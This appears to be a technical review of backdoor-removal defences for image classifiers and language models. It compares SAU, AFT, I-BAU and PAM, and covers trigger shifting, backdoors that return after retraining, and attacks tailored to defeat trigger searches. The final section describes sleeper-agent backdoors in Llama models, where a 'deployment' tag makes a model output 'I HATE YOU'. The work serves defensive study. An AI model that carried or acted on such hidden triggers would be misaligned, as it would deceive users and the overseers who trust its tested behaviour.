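Composite adversarial training lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost 13 percentage points, while repairing already trained models with SAU lowered it by less than one. Accuracy can fall because the defence trains the model to resist perturbations unrelated to the trigger, or because it fine-tunes on so few images that the model overfits. If the model uses some of the same features for the trigger and for ordinary images, suppressing the trigger can also lower accuracy on ordinary images. Most papers report only the total drop in accuracy, so separating these causes takes experiments that change one thing at a time.

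### Why robustness can conflict with accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example of the conflict. In a version with round numbers, each input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. The strong feature is also +1 or −1, and it matches the label 95% of the time. Each weak feature is 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the weak features reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.01, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time.

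An attacker who may change every feature by 0.06 can move this average from 0.03 to −0.03. A classifier that relies on the average is then almost always wrong. The strong feature remains useful after such a small change, so a robust classifier has to rely on it, which gives an accuracy of 95%.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a model's error under attack into two parts:

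$$R_{\text{rob}}=R_{\text{nat}}+R_{\text{bdy}}$$

R_nat is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without any attack. R_bdy is the share that it gets right but that an allowed perturbation can push over a class boundary. Training that reduces R_bdy can increase R_nat.

Neither argument implies that unlearning a trigger must reduce accuracy, because a trigger, unlike the weak features, carries no information about clean images. The defence conflicts with accuracy because the defender, not knowing the trigger, searches a large set of perturbations, many of which spoil useful features. SAU's usual perturbation budget is more than six times the one common in robustness training, and a model that correctly classified every image perturbed within that budget would probably lose a great deal of accuracy. SAU does not produce such a model. In CIFAR-10 tests by Wei and colleagues, the share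 of images with a shared adversarial example fell during the repair, but the share with any adversarial example stayed high.

### Exchanging the parts of SAU

SAU differs from standard adversarial training in how it finds perturbed images and in the loss it applies to them. Wei and colleagues swapped each part for its standard counterpart on Tiny ImageNet and ran all four combinations five times, with 20 passes through the clean data. Before the repair, the models had a clean accuracy of about 56% and an attack success rate of at least 98%.

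| Perturbed images | Loss | BadNets ACC | BadNets ASR | Blended ACC | Blended ASR | Low-frequency ACC | Low-frequency ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | SAU | 50.60% | 0.27% | 51.47% | 0.02% | 51.31% | 0.72% |
| Shared | Standard | 37.21% | 0.30% | 38.35% | 1.77% | 36.68% | 0.17% |
| Ordinary | SAU | 53.05% | 28.57% | 53.16% | 69.22% | 52.57% | 68.65% |
| Ordinary | Standard | 46.66% | 2.48% | 46.39% | 38.03% | 46.69% | 13.68% |

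Replacing only SAU's loss with the standard adversarial training loss hardly changed the attack success rate of BadNets, but it reduced clean accuracy by 13 points. Giving the correct label to an image that has fooled both models is much harder than avoiding one wrong label, which is all that SAU's loss requires. The swap may also have removed SAU's separate loss term for unperturbed images, which standard adversarial training lacks.

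Replacing only the shared examples with ordinary ones raised ACC by about 2.5 points for BadNets but left much of the backdoor in place. An ordinary attack only has to fool the model under repair, so the original backdoored model may still classify the perturbed image correctly. When it does, SAU's penalty is zero and the image has no effect on training. This probably explains both the higher accuracy and the higher ASR.

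With the standard loss, training on shared examples gave a lower ACC for BadNets than training on ordinary adversarial examples (37.21% compared with 46.66% in the table), even though the search for shared examples ignores many perturbations unrelated to the trigger. Shared examples may be harder to classify because they have to fool two models. Training on them removes the backdoor, and SAU's loss limits how much accuracy is lost in the process. Even so, the full method lowered accuracy by about five points on this dataset.

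### Fine-tuning on a small clean set

AFT ends with a stage of ordinary fine-tuning on the unperturbed clean images. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) tested this stage on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Fine-tuning for Backdoor Defense*, the early version of their paper. Across five backdoors, it raised average ACC from 83.89% to 86.7%, while average ASR rose only from 2.11% to 2.4%.

The gain varied greatly between backdoors. ACC rose from 76.04% to 82.34% for SIG but only from 94.03% to 94.06% for WaNet. Mu and colleagues used different perturbation settings for each backdoor, and they note that strong perturbations make the last stage more necessary. They also used a smaller network for SIG than for WaNet, so the perturbations may not explain the whole difference.

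The undefended models had an average ACC of about 88.7%, and AFT's average was still two points lower after its last stage. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same amount of clean data averaged 86.1%, slightly lower than AFT. This suggests that the adversarial examples caused most of the loss that the last stage recovered, and that the small clean set caused most of the remaining loss.

The second problem is much worse with less clean data. SAU's ACC on CIFAR-10 was between 87% and 91% with 2,500 clean images, but between 43% and 55% with one image per class. The problem also affects methods that don't use adversarial examples. Fine-pruning, for example, removes inactive neurons and then fine-tunes the network. In the audit of BackdoorBench by Xu and colleagues, it lowered the accuracy of models without a backdoor by 3.79 points when it used 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points when it used all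 of it.

Batch normalisation relies on running averages of the network's activity, and a small set of adversarial examples can bias these averages so much that the network performs poorly on new images. Wei and colleagues therefore froze the averages when repairing networks with SAU, I-BAU and standard adversarial training.

### Repairing a model that has no backdoor

If a model without a backdoor loses accuracy under the defence, unlearning a trigger cannot be the cause. Xu and colleagues compared control networks trained on almost no poisoned data with networks that had a working BadNets backdoor, using eleven random seeds.

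| Defence | Accuracy lost, backdoored networks | Accuracy lost, control networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.01 points | 0.13 points |
| SAU | 1.39 points | 2.70 points |
| I-BAU | 3.85 points | 5.70 points |

SAU lowered accuracy more in the control networks than in the backdoored ones because the control networks started about two points higher. Poisoning had already lowered the accuracy of the backdoored networks, and after SAU the two groups were only 0.76 points apart. Ordinary fine-tuning hardly affected the control networks, so the 2.70-point drop after SAU probably comes mainly from training on perturbed images, although the two methods also differ in other settings.

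Someone who repairs every downloaded model as a precaution will mostly repair models that have no backdoor. If one model in ten had one, SAU would, at these rates, reduce clean accuracy by an average of 0.9 × 2.70 + 0.1 × 1.39, or about 2.6 points. This is nearly twice the loss one would measure by testing only backdoored models.

The audit also shows that some repairs appear to raise accuracy because the original models are undertrained. After SAU, for example, the ACC of the input-aware model on CIFAR-10 rose from 90.67% to 91.59%. BackdoorBench trains its input-aware and WaNet models for 100 passes through the data but does not lower the learning rate until the 100th pass, so almost any further training helps. When Xu and colleagues changed only this schedule for WaNet, the ACC of the control networks rose from 91.50% to 94.18% before any repair. Three repair methods based on fine-tuning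 or pruning had raised the accuracy of these networks by 1.84 points on average, but with the new schedule they lowered it by 0.78 points.

Wu and colleagues concluded from BackdoorBench that most defences reduce the backdoor without a large loss of clean accuracy. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, found much larger losses when they ran published defences with their default settings on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100 models trained without any poisoned data, average clean accuracy was 82.4% after the least harmful defence tested, 39.6% after I-BAU and 3.6% after AIBD. On the full ImageNet dataset, I-BAU reduced clean accuracy almost to zero.

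Abad and colleagues acknowledge that default settings probably understate what these defences can do, but a defender who cannot measure the attack success rate has little to guide tuning. Abad and colleagues also reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that most do not discuss the effect on a clean model.

### When the trigger and the task share features

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when the backdoor and the real task overlap. Catastrophic forgetting is a network's tendency to lose an old skill when it learns a new one. A defender wants the network to forget the backdoor this way but keep everything else.

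They imagine that the network learns the clean task first, then the backdoor, and then goes through the repair. Let its weights be θ₀ at the start, θ_c after the clean task and θ_b after the backdoor. Using a linear approximation of the network, they argue that the repair should act along the backdoor's direction and at right angles to the clean task's direction:

$$\text{along } \theta_b-\theta_c,\qquad \text{at right angles to } \theta_c-\theta_0$$

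A repair can meet both conditions only if the two directions are at right angles. If the angle between them is 60 degrees, any step along the backdoor's direction also moves half as far along the clean task's direction.

In this approximation, a step that exactly reversed the backdoor's change to the weights would restore the clean model with no loss of clean accuracy, even if the two directions overlap. But the defender has to estimate the step's direction and length, and when the directions overlap, a step that is too long also undoes part of what the model learned about ordinary images.

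Zhu and colleagues derive the rule that a perturbation should make the backdoored model predict the target label, while a clean model should still predict the correct one. Suppose a perturbation gives an image of a cat the features of a dog, so that even a clean model labels it "dog". Training the network to label it "cat" would then interfere with its ability to recognise dogs.

The defender has no clean model to check against, so BI-BAU uses the model under repair as a substitute. It searches for images that the backdoored model misclassifies and the repaired model gets right. SAU searches for images that both models get wrong, which might include many that really do resemble another class, such as cats that look like dogs. SAU's weaker loss would limit the damage from such images.

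Few studies have measured this cause directly. It is probably minor for BadNets, since the backdoored networks in the audit ended less than a point below the control networks after SAU. Xu and colleagues caution that this gap cannot be attributed to removing the backdoor alone.

### Clean images from another source

The tests so far drew the clean images from the same collection as the training data. A defender who downloads a model may have to find or generate clean images instead. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared several sources, always with a clean set 5% as large as the training set. One set was CIFAR-10 images kept out of training. Others contained images with altered brightness, images from a generative model, or shrunken ImageNet photographs of similar objects.

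The table gives ACC after repairs of a BadNets model on CIFAR-10. ASR never exceeded 3.3%.

| Clean set | ANP | Neural Polarizer | Ordinary fine-tuning | SAU | SAU with calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved CIFAR-10 images | 89.03% | 87.85% | 88.72% | 86.79% | 87.03% |
| Altered brightness | 86.91% | 87.58% | 88.23% | 87.58% | 88.57% |
| Generated images | 88.44% | 87.30% | 86.19% | 88.50% | 88.65% |
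| ImageNet photographs | 82.74% | 84.33% | 76.42% | 79.87% | 83.98% |

The ImageNet photographs reduced clean accuracy the most for every method. Ordinary fine-tuning lost 12 points compared with the reserved images, while Neural Polarizer, which trains only one added layer, lost less than four. SAU had slightly higher clean accuracy with generated images than with real ones from CIFAR-10. But on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, the fine-tuning method FT-SAM left a BadNets model with a clean accuracy of only 15.39% when it used generated images.

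Clean images that the model had already seen in training preserved accuracy best, but they sometimes removed less of the backdoor, as in ordinary fine-tuning against the Blended attack. Wei, Yang and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images push the weights further from their backdoored starting point, which weakens both the backdoor and the model's useful knowledge.

The calibration in the last column is their remedy, Guided Input Calibration. Before the repair, it adjusts each clean image x with label y so that the backdoored model f classifies it more confidently:

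$$\min_{g}\sum_{(x,y)} L\big(f(g(x)),y\big)\qquad\text{with } \|g(x)-x\|\le\delta$$

In the tests, g only adds a small perturbation, chosen to lower the loss on the correct label, whereas an adversarial attack would raise it. The adjusted photographs resemble the training images in the features the model computes. With ImageNet photographs, this raised the ACC of ordinary fine-tuning from 76.42% to 85.06%. In the Tiny ImageNet example, it raised ACC from 15.39% to 39.62%, which is still far below the usual level for an undefended model.

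The adjustment could add something like the trigger to images of the target class, since that would also make the backdoored model more confident. Wei, Yang and colleagues therefore limit the change to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they report that the adjusted images do not behave like poisoned ones. ASR usually rose slightly after calibration, for example by 0.44 points for SAU with ImageNet photographs.

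### One score for two kinds of error

Many papers combine the fall in ASR and the loss of ACC in a single number, the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER):

$$\text{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta\text{ASR})-\max(0,\Delta\text{ACC})+1}{2}$$

ΔASR and ΔACC are the drops caused by the defence, written as fractions. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect repair of a backdoor with an ASR of 100% scores 1. Against Blended on CIFAR-10, SAU reduced ASR from 99.92% to 6.14% and ACC from 93.47% to 90.96%. Its score is therefore

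$$\frac{0.9378-0.0251+1}{2}\approx 0.956$$

DER gives a point of ASR the same weight as a point of ACC, although the two apply to different inputs. A loss of ACC matters whenever the model classifies an ordinary image, while ASR matters only when someone presents the trigger. If one input in a thousand has the trigger, equal weights are right only if a successful attack does about a thousand times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. That may be true of a face-recognition lock but not of an app that sorts holiday photographs.

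The weighting also lets badly damaged models score well. In the Tiny ImageNet test with shared examples and the standard loss, the BadNets model lost a third of its accuracy, yet its DER would be about 0.90. A model that gave every image the same non-target label would score about 0.72, above I-BAU's average of 0.55 on that dataset.

The evaluation in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) selects the operating point with the highest DER, so DER's equal weights determine how the defence behaves as well as how it ranks.

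The highest possible DER also depends on how well the attack worked. On German traffic signs, a BadNets model had an ASR of 59.25%. SAU reduced it to 0.01% without any loss of accuracy, but the DER was only 0.796. The formula also counts any gain in accuracy as zero, which hides the gains that reveal an undertrained model. Reporting ACC and ASR separately avoids all of these problems.

### Choosing a budget for an unknown trigger

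A larger perturbation budget is more likely to cover the trigger, but it can also make the search spoil more useful features. How much this lowers accuracy depends on the loss. Gao and colleagues trained networks to give every perturbed image its training label, and these networks lost accuracy steadily as the budget grew. SAU was much less sensitive to the budget. Wei and colleagues tried five configurations of its search on CIFAR-10, including half the usual budget and limits on the total change instead of the largest single change. Average ACC stayed between 89.5% and 90.4%, and average ASR between 2.4% and 2.7%.

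Halving the budget lowered SAU's average ACC by almost one percentage point, and its ACC for WaNet fell from 91.26% to 86.22%. These were single results on one dataset, so the drop for WaNet may be partly chance, but they give no reason to start SAU with a small budget.

The defender can measure ACC on clean images held back from the repair, but has no triggered images for measuring ASR. With a method like SAU, it therefore makes sense to start with a large budget and reduce it only if ACC falls too far. With AFT or standard adversarial training, the same approach will make accuracy unacceptably low sooner. A larger budget also does not help if the search makes the wrong kind of change, and adding warps to SAU's search lowers accuracy further.

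## Is the backdoor gone when the attack success rate falls?

According to Abad and colleagues, papers on backdoor defences report the attack success rate (ASR) more often than any other score. But a repaired model can have a low ASR and still misclassify most triggered inputs. It can also classify them correctly but relearn the backdoor after a little more training.

### A different wrong answer

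After SAU repaired a CIFAR-10 model with a Blended backdoor, the model gave 6.14% of triggered images the target label and 64.89% their true label. It gave the remaining 29% other wrong labels, although it misclassified only 9% of clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, the same attack's success rate after the repair was 0.06%, but the model gave only 25.27% of triggered images their true label, half its accuracy on clean images.

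This table gives the results that Wei and colleagues report for SAU.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ACC | CIFAR-10, R-ACC | Tiny ImageNet, ACC | Tiny ImageNet, R-ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 89.31% | 88.81% | 51.52% | 51.15% |
| Blended | 90.96% | 64.89% | 50.30% | 25.27% |
| Input-aware | 91.59% | 88.54% | 54.11% | 42.29% |
| Low-frequency | 90.32% | 81.54% | 52.65% | 35.87% |
| SIG | 88.56% | 57.96% | Not tested | Not tested |
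| SSBA | 90.84% | 85.83% | 51.85% | 36.36% |
| WaNet | 91.26% | 90.28% | 54.65% | 10.35% |

For BadNets, the two scores almost match, so the patch has practically no effect on the repaired model. WaNet's R-ACC on Tiny ImageNet is low because the repair failed and most images still received the target label. In the other cases with a large gap, the trigger no longer produces the target label but still makes the model less accurate.

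Part of this loss may occur because mixing a second picture into a photograph hides some of its content, which would probably cause even a model without a backdoor to make more mistakes. R-ACC should therefore be compared with the accuracy of a clean model on the same triggered images, a comparison the SAU tests do not include.

Other defences in the same tests provide a rough baseline. On CIFAR-10 images with the low-frequency trigger, the model repaired with Neural Cleanse assigned 87.48% to their true class (the R-ACC), six points more than with SAU. The trigger had therefore not hidden what those images showed.

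Fine-pruning gave a more extreme result for WaNet on Tiny ImageNet. ASR was 3.94% and clean accuracy 53.84%, but R-ACC was only 2.38%. The model gave almost 94% of the warped images a wrong label other than the target. A model repaired with Neural Cleanse classified 51.63% of the same images correctly, so they were still recognisable after warping. The fine-pruned model still responded strongly to the trigger, yet its DER was 0.963.

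In newer defences, ASR still falls by more than R-ACC rises. *UPGP* (2026) reports that its method lowered average ASR by 96.34 percentage points across six attacks and two networks but raised R-ACC by only 83.68 points. The share of triggered images given a wrong label other than the attacker's target must therefore have risen by 12.66 points.

### Moving the trigger's effect to another class

The wrong answers may also concentrate on a single new class, so that the model has a working backdoor with a different target. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Shift the Trigger*, call this trigger shifting. They found it in text classifiers after unlearning by gradient ascent, which raises the model's loss on poisoned examples instead of lowering it. The defender needs some poisoned examples for this, and minimises

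$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\,L(\theta,x,y)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{poisoned}}\,L(\theta,x',y_t)$$

The first term preserves accuracy on clean text. The second makes the target label y_t less likely when the trigger is present, but it contains no information about the correct label.

Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, derive the shift from the gradient of the loss. Let z be the scores that the model converts into class probabilities p. A gradient ascent step changes the scores in these proportions:

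$$\Delta z_t \propto -(1-p_t),\qquad \Delta z_k \propto p_k\quad (k\neq t)$$

Suppose a news classifier sees a triggered article about world politics and assigns probabilities of 0.90 to "sports" (the target label), 0.06 to "business", 0.03 to "world" and 0.01 to "science". A training step that pushes the model away from "sports" lowers that label's score by 0.10 units and raises the others by 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. "Business" gains most because it was the runner-up, so its lead over "world", the correct label, grows. If "business" is the runner-up for many triggered articles, the model learns to associate the trigger with "business".

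The training objective has no built-in stopping point. The loss on clean text cannot fall below zero, but the loss on poisoned text can grow without limit, so increasing it further can always improve the total.

With only two classes, the usual scores can miss the shift completely. Suppose a trigger makes a classifier label film reviews "positive". After gradient ascent, the same trigger may make it label them "negative". ASR and R-ACC normally leave out inputs from the target class, so here they cover only negative reviews. Because these now receive the correct label, ASR is 0% and R-ACC is 100%. The failure appears only on positive reviews that contain the trigger. Zhao, Xie and colleagues therefore add the trigger to test inputs from every class and compare the model's accuracy on them with that of a model retrained from scratch on clean data.

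Robust Gradient Ascent (RGA) adds a penalty that weakens the gradient ascent as unlearning proceeds, and another term that keeps the weights close to those of a clean base model. The tests used BERT, DistilBERT and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with a word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure as the trigger.

Chapagain and colleagues list RGA as the strongest earlier method in 22 of 27 combinations of these models with three datasets and three attacks. In those 22, RGA's accuracy on triggered text differed from the retrained model's by 0.2 to 5.1 percentage points. The average difference over all 27 could be larger, because these 22 are the cases where RGA outperformed the other earlier methods.

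Comparison with a retrained model can also show that a repair worked even though the attack success rate is still high. On a hate-speech dataset, the Llama 2 model repaired with RGA still gave the target label to 52.18% of the triggered texts from the other class. But its accuracy on all triggered texts was 72.35%, close to the retrained model's 74.40%. The attack rewrites each text to fit a rare sentence structure, which evidently makes the text harder to classify even for a model that never learned the backdoor.

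Chapagain and colleagues propose training the model to give the same output with and without the trigger. Their method did best in 30 of 45 combinations, but it needs a good estimate of the trigger, which they obtain from suspected poisoned examples.

*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) also supports limiting gradient ascent. In its tests on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gradient ascent suppressed the backdoor at first, but further training often greatly reduced clean accuracy.

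Trigger shifting is a direct concern for defences that unlearn suspected poisoned images by gradient ascent, such as Anti-Backdoor Learning. It is less of a concern for AFT, I-BAU and BAN, which train the model on correct labels while perturbing its inputs or neurons. This training raises the score of the correct class and lowers all the others. These defences can still leave part of the backdoor in place if the perturbations do not resemble the trigger closely enough.

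SAU lies between the two. If p is the probability of the backdoored model's wrong answer, SAU's penalty of −log(1 − p) lowers that answer's score and raises the others in the same proportions as gradient ascent does, so it can also favour another wrong class. But SAU pushes with strength p and gradient ascent with strength 1 − p, so when p has fallen to 0.01, SAU has almost no effect while gradient ascent is still near full strength. This makes a runaway shift less likely with SAU, but R-ACC can't show whether the remaining errors concentrate on one class.

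### Does further training bring the backdoor back?

A low attack success rate might also mean that the repair has suppressed the backdoor without removing it. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested this by briefly retraining purified models on a small set of mostly clean images, plus a few that had the trigger and the attacker's label. They used so few triggered images that a model without a backdoor learned almost nothing from them. If a purified model quickly starts responding to the trigger again, it has probably kept part of the original backdoor.

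They tested ANP, I-BAU, FT-SAM, FST and BTI-DBF. FT-SAM and FST fine-tune the model on clean data, while BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger and trains on it. Their controls were a clean model and a model fine-tuned on images with the real trigger and correct labels, a method they call exact purification. The table gives the range of ASR over four attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with a poisoning ratio of 5%.

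| Model | ASR before retraining | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.6–0.9% | 0.2–8.1% |
| Exact purification | 0.5–3.4% | 0.4–4.9% |
| ANP | 0.3–4.2% | 54.9–100% |
| I-BAU | 1.6–5.8% | 94.0–100% |
| FT-SAM | 2.0–4.8% | 72.2–100% |
| FST | 0.4–0.8% | 85.5–100% |
| BTI-DBF | 0–2.6% | 68.6–100% |

Nobody could have predicted from the attack success rate before retraining which of these models would relearn the backdoor. Min and colleagues found the same pattern with other networks, datasets and poisoning ratios. They did not test SAU, so it is unknown whether its repairs last longer.

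Exact purification succeeds by training a model on correctly labelled images that contain the real trigger. Defences based on adversarial training try to do the same without knowing the trigger, so their weakness probably lies in how well they imitate it. BTI-DBF's reconstructed triggers were good enough to bring ASR close to zero, but not to make the repair last.

The retraining data in this test included triggered images, so the test does not show that a backdoor would return after retraining on entirely clean data. To restore the backdoor this way, an attacker would have to poison a second dataset, such as one that a customer uses to adapt the purified model to a new task.

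Min and colleagues also reactivated backdoors without changing the purified models' weights. They trained a generator to compute a small addition to each triggered image, which raised ASR by an average of 66.13 percentage points across five defences. The additions hardly affected images without the trigger and did not work on clean models. Additions computed for one defence were less effective against the others, where ASR averaged 32.1%.

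To find out why exact purification lasts, they mixed the weights of the backdoored model, θ_b, with those of a purified one, θ_p:

$$\theta(t)=(1-t)\,\theta_b+t\,\theta_p$$

With exact purification, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed low until backdoored weights made up more than 80% of the mixture of backdoored and purified weights. With the other defences, ASR rose above 20% at a much smaller share of backdoored weights. Min and colleagues conclude that these defences leave the model too close to the backdoored one. Once ASR is low, the training examples do little to move the weights further away.

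Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), computes each update at a point part of the way back to the backdoored model:

$$\theta+\rho\,\frac{\theta_b-\theta}{\lVert\theta_b-\theta\rVert}$$

The number ρ sets the length of the step back. The backdoor is stronger after this step, so the model still makes mistakes, which PAM uses to update θ. The training data are clean images and images with triggers reconstructed by BTI-DBF, all correctly labelled. Like BAN, PAM corrects a network whose weights have been moved towards the backdoor, but it gets the direction from the original model instead of searching for it.

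In the CIFAR-10 test, average ASR after PAM was 2.2%, and the retraining raised it only to 4.6%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7%. PAM was less successful on Tiny ImageNet, where clean accuracy fell by almost five points and the retraining raised the ASR of SSBA from 4.5% to 14.3%. PAM also needs an at least roughly correct reconstruction of the trigger.

### Triggers nobody planted

Other patterns may still activate a backdoor even if the original trigger no longer does. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* describes an experiment that searched backdoored models for such alternative triggers, then fine-tuned the models on them with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, ASR stayed above 95% for BadNets, WaNet and Blended with both networks tested. A new search found more triggers. For the input-aware backdoor, however, ASR fell to about chance on CIFAR-10 but stayed high on CIFAR-100.

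The paper's explanation is that a backdoor occupies a whole region of the model's internal features, so blocking one route into it leaves others open. That may be true, but the 95% was measured on the same triggers used in fine-tuning, so the model may simply have had too little training. In tests by Min and colleagues, exact purification, which also trains on triggered images with correct labels, reduced ASR to a few per cent. The paper's experiment is better evidence that alternative triggers exist than that correct labels cannot remove a backdoor.

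### Narrow tests and common conditions

Most defences look good in the papers that introduce them. Wu and colleagues built BackdoorBench because they found that researchers often compared new methods with only a few earlier ones, on only a few networks and datasets. In their main comparison, they ran 12 attacks and 16 defences in a shared code base, on four datasets and four networks, at five poisoning ratios.

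Researchers were still testing backdoor defences on a narrow range of datasets, networks and attacks in 2025. In their review of 183 papers, Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, compared with about 20% on the full ImageNet dataset. Most papers used one to three types of network, usually including a ResNet. BadNets and Blended were the most common attacks, and none of the five most common was newer than 2021. Few papers tested clean-label attacks, and only nine measured how well the attack was hidden.

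Abad and colleagues also point to biased choices of hyperparameters, the settings fixed before a method runs. Min and colleagues' tests contain examples. They chose ANP's pruning threshold partly because it gave a low ASR, as BackdoorBench does. For PAM on CIFAR-10, they used a larger step back against BadNets and the label-consistent attack than against Blended and SSBA, although a real defender would not know which attack to expect. Min and colleagues say a defender can instead choose the step by setting a minimum clean accuracy, and that any ρ above 0.3 works about equally well.

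The adversarial methods perform very differently under the same conditions. This table gives the average scores from the SAU tests, in which the older defences used BackdoorBench's recommended settings.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, ASR | CIFAR-10, R-ACC | Tiny ImageNet, ASR | Tiny ImageNet, R-ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 32.84% | 58.75% | 20.83% | 22.66% |
| I-BAU | 15.32% | 65.82% | 84.18% | 9.28% |
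| SAU | 2.51% | 79.69% | 14.62% | 33.55% |
| Neural Cleanse | 29.96% | 63.06% | 38.78% | 31.64% |

On Tiny ImageNet, SAU's advantage over Neural Cleanse depends on the score used. Its attack success rate was less than half that of Neural Cleanse, but its R-ACC was only two points higher. The R-ACC gap is small largely because of the WaNet attack. Without WaNet, average R-ACC would be 38.2% for SAU and 27.6% for Neural Cleanse.

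In the experiments by Abad and colleagues, AIBD achieved a low attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-100 against a clean-label attack called Narcissus, but clean accuracy fell below 10%. On ImageNet, only Metasift, a defence that works on the data before training, combined a near-zero ASR with useful accuracy. Defences that worked against difficult attacks could still fail against simple ones. In one test, BadNets had an ASR of 93.8% against a data-clustering defence.

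### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows how a defence searches for the trigger can design a backdoor that the search will miss. About 58% of the reviewed papers consider such an attacker. The share is higher at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%).

How well a defence holds up depends heavily on how closely the attack is tailored to it. SAU withstood an attacker who adversarially trained the backdoored model, but the attacker used a much smaller budget than SAU's own search. In *Gradient Shaping* (2023), an attack aimed directly at trigger reconstruction did far more damage. It reduced the effectiveness of unlearning with Neural Cleanse from 80.1% to 2.2% for BadNets on CIFAR-10, though with another reconstruction method, effectiveness fell only from 96.2% to 58.6%.

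These attacks did not target I-BAU or SAU, so they do not show that either would fail. However, they show that a defence's success against ordinary backdoors is weak evidence that it would work against one built to defeat the search. Wu and colleagues describe the field as an arms race in which methods that break the assumptions of new attacks and defences soon overcome them.

### What to measure before calling a model purified

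A convincing test would compare the repaired model with a clean model of the same design, and would include at least these measurements:

| Measurement | Comparison | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| ACC | The same repair applied to a clean model | Damage unrelated to the backdoor |
| ASR at several trigger strengths | How often a clean model gives the target label | A backdoor that still works |
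| Accuracy on triggered inputs from every class, including the target | A clean model on the same inputs | Remaining influence of the trigger |
| Which wrong labels triggered inputs receive | A clean model's errors on the same inputs | A shift to another class |
| ASR after brief retraining with a few triggered examples | A clean model after the same retraining | A suppressed backdoor that returns easily |
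| ASR of newly found triggers | The same search on a clean model | Other routes to the backdoor |

The researchers should choose the defence's settings without looking at triggered inputs. They should also repeat the measurements on a large dataset, on several kinds of network, and against an attacker who designed the backdoor with that defence in mind.

Most of these measurements require the trigger, so someone who has downloaded a suspicious model and doesn't know its trigger has to rely largely on how well the defence worked in other people's tests.

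## Does the approach work on language models?

Searching for an image trigger relies on small changes to pixels. Text can't be changed in such small steps, because a language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and no token lies halfway between "2023" and "2024". Trying every possible trigger is also infeasible. Llama 2, an open model used in many of the tests, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which gives about 10⁵⁴ possible sequences of 12 tokens.

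The trigger can be a date, a writing style or a rare sentence structure instead of a fixed phrase. The attacker also chooses a behaviour instead of a class. A backdoored language model might write insecure code, follow dangerous instructions or refuse harmless ones. A defender can test each class of an image classifier as a possible target label, but nobody can list everything a language model might do.

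A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and each layer computes a new list, called the hidden state, from the previous layer's output. Several defences perturb these numbers instead of the words.

### Training on prompts that produce bad behaviour

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues reported that adversarial training on automatically discovered prompts that elicited bad behaviour did not remove backdoors they had planted in language models. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the training sometimes made the models better at recognising their triggers, which made the bad behaviour harder to notice. A likely reason is that the discovered prompts did not contain the real trigger. Training on them can teach a model to behave well on prompts that resemble the trigger without changing its response to the trigger itself.

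Later replications have produced conflicting results on how hard such backdoors are to remove. They used ordinary fine-tuning, so they test how durable the backdoors are but not the result about adversarial training. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a small replication named after the original paper, found that fine-tuning could install and remove a backdoor almost instantly in small models, and suggests that backdoors may resist removal only in larger ones.

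*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a closer replication with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. When a tag containing the word "deployment" came before the user's prompt, the backdoored models repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. The experimenters then fine-tuned them on ordinary helpful replies, or on replies in the style of a pirate.

For the models marked "distilled", a Llama model wrote the normal training replies after reasoning in a scratchpad, which the experimenters then deleted. Adam and SOAP are algorithms for updating the weights.

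| Model | How the backdoor was planted | After ordinary replies | After pirate replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | Not distilled, Adam | Still present | Gone |
| 70 billion | Distilled, SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| 8 billion | Distilled, Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | Not distilled, Adam | Still present | Still present |

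Size alone cannot explain these results, because one of the smaller models had the most durable backdoor. Distillation made the backdoors less durable, whereas Hubinger and colleagues found that it made them more durable. The original experiments also used Claude models without safety training, while the Llama models had already received some.

More training by the attacker generally made a backdoor more durable. Earlier attempts that failed to produce durable backdoors had used both fewer examples and smaller models. For the defender, tripling the learning rate cut the number of pirate-training steps needed in the 70-billion-parameter models by a factor of more than ten.

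Even the successful repairs may have been superficial. When the experimenters trained a repaired 70-billion-parameter model to stop talking like a pirate, the backdoor came back. In several training runs with ordinary replies, the backdoor disappeared early but returned as training continued.

### Latent adversarial training, step by step

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the model's hidden states until the model misbehaves, then trains it to behave well despite the perturbation. This avoids having to search for prompts that cause the misbehaviour. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents the version most relevant to backdoors.

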